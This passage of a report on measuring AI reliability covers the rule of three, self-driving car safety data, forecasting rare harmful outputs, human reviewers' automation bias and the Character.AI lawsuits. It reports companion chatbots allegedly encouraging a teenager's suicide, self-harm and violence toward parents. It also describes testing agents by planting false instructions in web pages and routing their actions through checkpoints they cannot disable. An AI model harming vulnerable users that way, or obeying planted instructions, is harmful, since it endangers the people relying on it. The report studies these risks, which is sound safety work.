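Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

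| Limit | Failure-free testing needed | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | A modest test |
| One in a million uses | 3 million uses | Practical only if a computer runs and marks the test |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines |

A model that never made a certain mistake in its 130 attempts at Rabanser and colleagues' airline test could still make that mistake on up to about 2.3% of tasks. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the tester who planned 3,000 uses would then need about 4,700, with no second failure.

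AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, which puts 3 million test conversations within reach. But a person or program has to judge every answer, and if the judge misses half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, because polite, scripted questions are weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to a confused person.

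### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 are still the main references on why tests cannot prove extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered two alternatives to impractically long tests. One was to extrapolate from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs, but the last bugs appear so rarely that waiting for them is also impractical. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote, which helps enough only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had already found that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and checking for independence at such low failure rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

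In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if engineers start with no particular opinion about a program's failure rate and see it run for t hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. Other evidence, such as careful development or a good record with similar programs, allows a somewhat stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't think it could make up for such a large shortfall in failure-free hours.

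Butler and Finelli's argument is about what engineers can know in advance, and a system can be safe before anyone can prove it. Airliners contain a great deal of software and are extremely safe. By the National Academies' figures, someone who took one jet flight every day in 2022's conditions would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But that record built up over many millions of flights, and nobody had demonstrated that level of safety before the aircraft first carried passengers.

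Engineers can also design a system so that its safety depends less on the complicated part. Suppose an AI system that suggests drug doses proposes a massive overdose in one of every 1,000 suggestions, and a simple limiter on the pump fails to block one in every 10,000 of those overdoses. If the failures are independent, a massive overdose gets through once in 10 million suggestions. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 30 million trials without a failure, whereas testing the limiter alone would take about 30,000. The case for independence is also much stronger than it would be for two language models, because the limiter only compares a number with a maximum.

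A limiter works when engineers can define the dangerous output simply. A dose limiter would not stop a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for a particular patient. And nobody has an equivalent limit for a conversation that leaves a lonely person worse off over several weeks.

### What self-driving cars have shown so far

Driving is the best test of these ideas because companies and governments count both the failures and the miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, whose fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

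| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

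The 275 million miles come from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. The last row assumes that the car is 20% better and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a car that is only 5% better, the distance for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. RAND's argument about the harm of waiting began with a car 10% safer than human drivers, and a fleet of this size could not have shown that improvement in time.

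Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because the calculations are based on a human death rate that is known exactly and doesn't change. The actual rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. But a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than average, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

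By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
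|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. The differences are far too large to be luck, and the biggest reductions are in some of the most dangerous kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with about 93. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

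Waymo publishes these figures about its own product, so outside checks are important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research body, examined crashes up to December 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the institute's figure for injury crashes at 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's. The institute's sample was smaller than Waymo's, with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The institute also relied on Waymo for mileage data, and it could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because it had no mileage for them.

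The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look better. The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

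Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Its most serious crash category includes deaths, so it can have had at most about three fatal crashes, apart from any for which it is still waiting for a police report. Three would be a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Even if there were none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about 1.1. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers is 1.09, so a record with no fatal crashes would still fall just short of their easiest test.

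This is only a rough check, because the national figure counts deaths on every kind of road and Waymo's miles are on city streets. A company that has cut serious injuries by 95% has probably cut deaths too. Waymo also has some indirect evidence from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that humans had can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

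### Searching for rare failures

Accelerated testing deliberately makes rare failures more likely, so developers don't have to wait for them to happen by chance. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this with AI. Testers can run the system far more often than its users would, feed it damaged or hostile inputs, or make its surroundings worse, for example by making its tools fail. To test an AI agent, they might plant false instructions in a web page or corrupt the agent's stored memory, then watch whether it detects the problem and recovers.

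Such tests are good at finding failures but much worse at measuring how often they will happen in ordinary use. An engineer who tests an electronic part in an oven can often estimate how many years it would last at room temperature, because the physics of heat and ageing is well understood. There is no comparable law for estimating how often ordinary users will see a failure that was found with a hostile prompt. Finding no failures is also less reassuring if the testers attacked the wrong weakness.

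*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to estimate that missing rate by extrapolating from the test questions most likely to draw a harmful answer. It uses the ten riskiest to estimate how fast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one question rises as the number of questions grows.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many questions, the exponent has halved from 8 to 4. The researchers found that such patterns tend to continue. If this one does, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

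The team tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly with questions about how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low makes a product look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

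An error of a factor of ten is impressive for a forecast of events that never occurred in the test, but each safety integrity level spans only a factor of ten, so the forecast could put a system in the wrong level. The researchers extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many questions as they tested, though they note that popular models receive billions a day. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers do so deliberately.

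Monitoring after release can partly make up for this, since it draws on how people actually use the system. Pan and colleagues recommend that an agent's tool calls, password requests and outgoing messages pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't switch off. The response can then depend on the danger, from an extra log entry to a request for human approval or a complete stop. Operators should record how many unsafe actions the checkpoint blocked and how many severe ones it missed.

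To turn such records into a failure rate, operators also need to know how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show why with data on four companies that tested self-driving cars in California from late 2017 to late 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements (times a car left self-driving mode) and Zoox had only 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per mile. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's change was too small to distinguish from chance. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of AI agent failures that also records how much the agents were used, so readers can learn from published incidents what goes wrong but not how often.

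Disengagements also show the risk of counting a common event in place of a rare one. They are frequent enough to give quick results, but the count misses cases where a car does something dangerous and neither the software nor the driver disengages. Counting only the rare event is worse, because somebody has to be harmed before the monitor records anything. A company can limit that harm by releasing a system to a few thousand people, then to more as the record of use without failure grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, each doubling of total use still carries up to an even chance of the first failure, so the company needs to be able to stop quickly.

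### When old evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes that the system and its uses stay the same, which is rarely true of AI systems. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the intended conditions of use and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence is no longer valid when the model, its data, its tools or its users change significantly. Pan and colleagues want developers to record every such change, including a new prompt, and to retest whatever it affects.

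An AI system's failure rate can rise because its users change, even if the software doesn't. For example, a chatbot might give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations with people in one vulnerable group, and never to anyone else. If that group has one in 1,000 of the conversations during a trial, the overall rate is one in 10 million, and a trial of 3 million conversations will probably find no dangerous answers. If the product then becomes popular with the group and they have a fifth of the conversations, the overall rate rises 200-fold to one in 50,000, even though the model is the same and the trial was accurate.

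Updates to a neural network are harder to judge than updates to an ordinary program. When a programmer changes one part of an ordinary program, engineers can often work out which other parts to retest. Retraining a neural network may alter millions of internal values, and the effects can appear in tasks that nobody meant to change. A cautious developer would start counting use from zero after each update, but then a company that updates its model every month could never support a claim that takes a year of use to test.

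Waymo deals with this by pooling the miles driven by different versions of its software. Its total of 271.3 million miles includes every version that has carried passengers or driven empty, and the company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is common in research on car safety, and recent versions account for most of the distance. Waymo still has to assume that the latest version is at least as safe as earlier ones. It checks this assumption before each release with simulations and other tests, and sets out the evidence in a "safety case", a written argument that the system is safe enough to use.

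Systems that learn from their own experience make the problem worse because they may change without anyone deciding to release an update. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change as a repair. The developer would give it a version number and have an independent tester test it and compare the failure rate before and after, and a person would approve any change with serious consequences. That comparison might take days for common failures, but for a failure that happens once in a million uses, the system would need about 3 million failure-free uses between one change and the next.

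## Does human review catch rare AI errors?

Many companies rely on a person to catch the errors that testing misses. How well this works depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors they notice. In a hypothetical case, an AI system makes a severe error in one of every 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors lets one through in every 50,000 outputs, and a reviewer who catches 40% lets one through in about every 17,000. Rabanser and colleagues would accept lower reliability from an agent if a person checks its work, which is reasonable only if that person's catch rate is high.

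Employers seldom know the catch rate. Someone who reviews 200 outputs a day would encounter one of these errors about every 50 working days, so an employer would have to wait about 20 years to see how that person handled 100 of them. The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't help, because someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time. Measuring the catch rate on common errors would probably overstate the rate for rare ones, because a good deal of research suggests that it falls as errors become rarer.

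### Why people miss rare targets

Most of that research is about searching images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of scans contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Some misses in such experiments are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "nothing there" key. People can catch those slips if they are allowed to correct their last answer, but the other misses are harder to fix.

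Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The results clearly indicate that when targets become rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items barely changed.

When severe errors are rare, most doubtful outputs are harmless, so reviewers who want to make as few mistakes as possible have reason to raise their threshold for rejecting an output. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, one of which contains a severe error. The reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it and wrongly rejects 100 good outputs. With a higher threshold, the reviewer has a 40% chance of catching the error and wrongly rejects only 10 good outputs. Average accuracy rises from 99% to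 99.9%, but the chance of missing the severe error triples, from 20% to 60%.

Professional searchers also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the threshold moved. In one of the experiments closest to real work, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The session also differed from normal work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

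Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. The threshold moved further when experimenters told people after every case whether they had been right, probably because this feedback taught them how rare targets were. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the threshold even moved the other way, and people counted more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. But the radiologists in the hospital missed more cancers even though no experimenter corrected them after each case, and reviewers can learn in other ways that errors are rare, for instance from the company that sells the system.

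It is hard to know what happens at one error in 10,000, because most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues collected used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few went below 1%. Across the studies, the threshold rose roughly linearly with the percentage-point gap between common and rare targets. If that trend continued, a fall in frequency from 2% to one in 10,000 would raise the threshold by only another 0.1 standard deviations.

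In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. Finding plenty of common items did not keep them alert to the rare ones, so a reviewer who corrects an AI system's small mistakes every day could still miss a rare, fatal one.

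Reviewers' attention also drifts. Early experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, found that people miss rare signals. Those experiments used brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, whereas an X-ray or an AI system's draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The extra viewing time doesn't help a reviewer who is thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter review sessions may help more than stricter instructions.

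### When a majority vote makes things worse

When individual reviewers are unreliable, a common response is to ask several people. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this approach on data from students who had sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells but got no feedback during the main task. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

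The researchers then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority verdict. Majority votes reduced errors in most conditions, but when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the groups missed more cancers than single students did, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones.

Voting strengthens whatever answer most reviewers tend to give. If three reviewers each miss 25% of errors independently, a majority of them miss about 16%. If each misses 60%, a majority miss about 65%. An employer could instead hold back an output whenever any reviewer objects. If three reviewers each miss 51% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error about 13% of the time. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. The employer would also have to deal with every false alarm any reviewer raised.

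Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. A third of the images were test images with known answers, and users got feedback only on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied the share of test images that showed cancerous cells (20% or 50%) and the way users answered (yes or no, or a probability).

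When 20% of the cells in both sets were cancerous, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Feedback on a balanced set of test images reduced the misses but raised the false alarms, so the two kinds of error became more equal. When the researchers combined nine yes-or-no answers from users who had seen the 20% test set, the groups missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed considerably fewer, since a person who would have answered "no" can still report a 40% chance of cancer.

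The best results in the 20% condition came from correcting the groups' probabilities, which were too low. Of the images that groups had rated about 36% likely to be cancerous, roughly 75% were. The correction turns a group's probability p into a new probability f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the test images, whose answers they knew. A positive β raises every estimate, so many cancerous cells that groups had rated below 50% moved above it. After the correction, the groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. Correcting each person's probabilities separately, without the group correction, raised individual misses to about 60%. The researchers think each person had seen too few test images for a stable correction.

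That is a large improvement for so little computation, but 20% is far from rare. If the false alarm rate stayed at 3% when only one output in 10,000 had a severe error, reviewers would wrongly flag about 300 good outputs for every severe error in the queue.

### When the AI answers first

The people in these experiments had to form their own view of each image. Someone who reviews an AI system's work already has its answer and may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

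*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features of the brain. In both experiments, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a correct and then a wrong AI suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI finding |
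|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

False AI findings had no visible effect on the most experienced aneurysm readers, but each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) also found conflicting results across studies on whether experts show automation bias.

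The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews avoids this problem because ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the missing mark as a sign that nothing was wrong, which is a serious problem if their job is to catch what the AI missed.

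*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial of doctors who had more reason to be careful. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

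The physicians who saw unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. All the physicians had both the training and the AI, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or how they would have done without the AI.

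The researchers then tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In this study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

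None of these trials directly measures how well people catch rare errors. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main test and for half of the written cases, far more often than in most AI products. The trials show whether people resist bad advice when it is common, which is a different skill from finding one bad answer among 10,000.

The catch rate for rare errors could well be lower. A reviewer who often sees the machine fail can learn to distrust it, and earlier research found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. But no patient's health depended on the answers in these trials, so the doctors may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

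### When people resist bad advice

People often reject an AI system's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and left GPT-4's real mistakes in its answers. GPT-4 was wrong on 20% to 35% of the cases, depending on the answer format. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning. But when GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong top answer 63% to 80% of the time.

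A catch rate of about 70% would be useful, though rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. Some of the radiologists who gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 might have reached it on their own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets changed theirs a little more than half as often as the public. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may have made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. But the cadets were also better at the task before they got any advice. They got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the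 public, so they had less reason to change their minds.

The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report with a suggested diagnosis, which the specialist read before the consultation. If specialists were copying the reports, their notes should have differed from notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot, but a program did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

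The specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each report, then met the patient and could gather their own evidence. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's summary cannot do that. The trial did not measure how many wrong reports the specialists caught, and comparing all the notes would be unlikely to reveal a few copied mistakes.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women, tested human readers in real conditions where cancer was rare. According to Sánchez, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that surfaced between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Any automation bias therefore did not cancel out the AI's help. But the figures do not separate these two effects, so they do not show how often readers caught the AI's mistakes.

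### What improves review

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments that failed to remove the prevalence effect. Researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, filmed them, split the image in two or made them wait before answering. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target did remove the effect, but people then picked a suspect in every image. When researchers also asked whether the suspect was a target, the effect came back.

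**Planted test errors** have better support. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Detection improved when the researchers mixed in 50 test images that each had a T and told the students afterwards where it was. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms did not rise, although they had risen in an earlier experiment with bursts of common targets.

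The benefit was limited to letters that appeared in the test images. Students who searched for two letters, when the test images contained only one, got no better at finding the other. In a version with eye tracking, where 80% of the test images had one letter and 20% had the other, detection across both letters rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common letter.

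Airports insert images of weapons into scans of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A company could similarly plant errors in AI outputs if it removed them before the outputs reached anyone. With 100 planted errors, it could measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points, without the 20-year wait. But if Becker and colleagues' results carry over, reviewers would get better only at finding the kinds of error the company had thought to plant.

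**An independent second check** can help a lot in theory. If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%, which leaves one severe error in about 28,000 outputs in the example at the start of this section. The evidence on pairs of human reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases were no better than double screening, so the choice between them may come down to cost.

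The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because a wrong verdict could influence theirs. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Where possible, a simple automatic check is more independent than a second person. For example, a dose limiter applies the same rule to every dose, and a programmer who reviews AI-written code can also run it.

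The evidence for **confidence signals** is one encouraging trial, the one with the traffic lights. It tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors, which may have been easier for other models to spot than genuine ones. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of models might give a genuine error a green light.

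People respond to such signals even when they are uninformative, so a misleading signal could make review worse. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in training. The description didn't indicate whether the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen that at random.

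**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** is sensible, but there is less direct evidence for it. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, and most people kept their answer. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order mattered. Answering first at least makes disagreements visible, so a company can send those cases to someone else. It works poorly for long documents, because the reviewer would have to write one before reading the AI's version.

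### What review costs

Human review can be well worth paying for even when it misses most errors. System B, the contract checker in an earlier section, costs its owner an average of about $100 per contract because it occasionally misses an expensive clause. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour could catch 40% of the missed clauses by spending two minutes on each contract, the company would spend $2 per contract to save about $40.

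A reviewer probably needs more than two minutes to find a missing clause. If review took an hour, it would cost $60 per contract and pay for itself only if the catch rate were above 60%. The company would also lose most of the time the AI was supposed to save, because a person would be reading every contract.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct outputs. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Requiring a person to approve every decision would not have prevented this, because the crew made the mistake.

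Reviewers may also lose some of their skill after they start working with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In the colonoscopies without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop. If the decline in skill is real, a catch rate that a company measures when it introduces an AI system may overstate how many errors reviewers catch a few months later, and the company would have to keep testing its reviewers as well as the AI.

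## Are companion chatbots a low-stakes use?

The evidence is now strong enough to conclude that any companion chatbot open to children or to people in crisis can give dangerous replies, not just dull or inaccurate ones. Nobody at the company reads a reply before the user does, so human review can't catch a dangerous one in time. But the evidence doesn't show how many people these chatbots have harmed, or whether they have harmed more people than they have helped.

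### Character.AI from launch to bankruptcy

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 and released its entertainment app to the public in 2022. Users could chat with characters based on real or fictional people, or create their own. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

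Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at 14. Garcia alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had held sexualised conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, she accused Character.AI of negligence and also asked for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from its product even if it wasn't careless. Other families also sued, one alleging that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

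In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its chatbots' output as speech, but Conway was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not decide whether Garcia's were.

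That October the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs, told Fortune (2025) that this was a "good first step" but left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. Jain also worried about young users suddenly losing a character they had come to depend on.

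Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the families' cases in January 2026, without disclosing terms or admitting liability. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same week, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots. In October 2026 Kentucky's attorney general gave Reuters passages that had been blacked out in the complaint. They describe conversations from 2025, after Garcia had sued, in which characters allegedly encouraged self-harm and disordered eating. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages, though Kentucky says some were children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour on the current app and couldn't. That is weak evidence of a fix, because even 100 attempts without a failure would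 be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company named several causes, not just the lawsuits, which weakens the bankruptcy as evidence against calling companion chatbots a low-stakes use. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blames its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, and says that AI entertainment has been costly to develop and grow. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also gives high development costs as the company's explanation, and puts its debts at more than $50 million.

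Character.AI's accounts suggest that its costs alone could have bankrupted it. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and many employees had quit because they doubted it would survive. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence of what severe errors cost a company.

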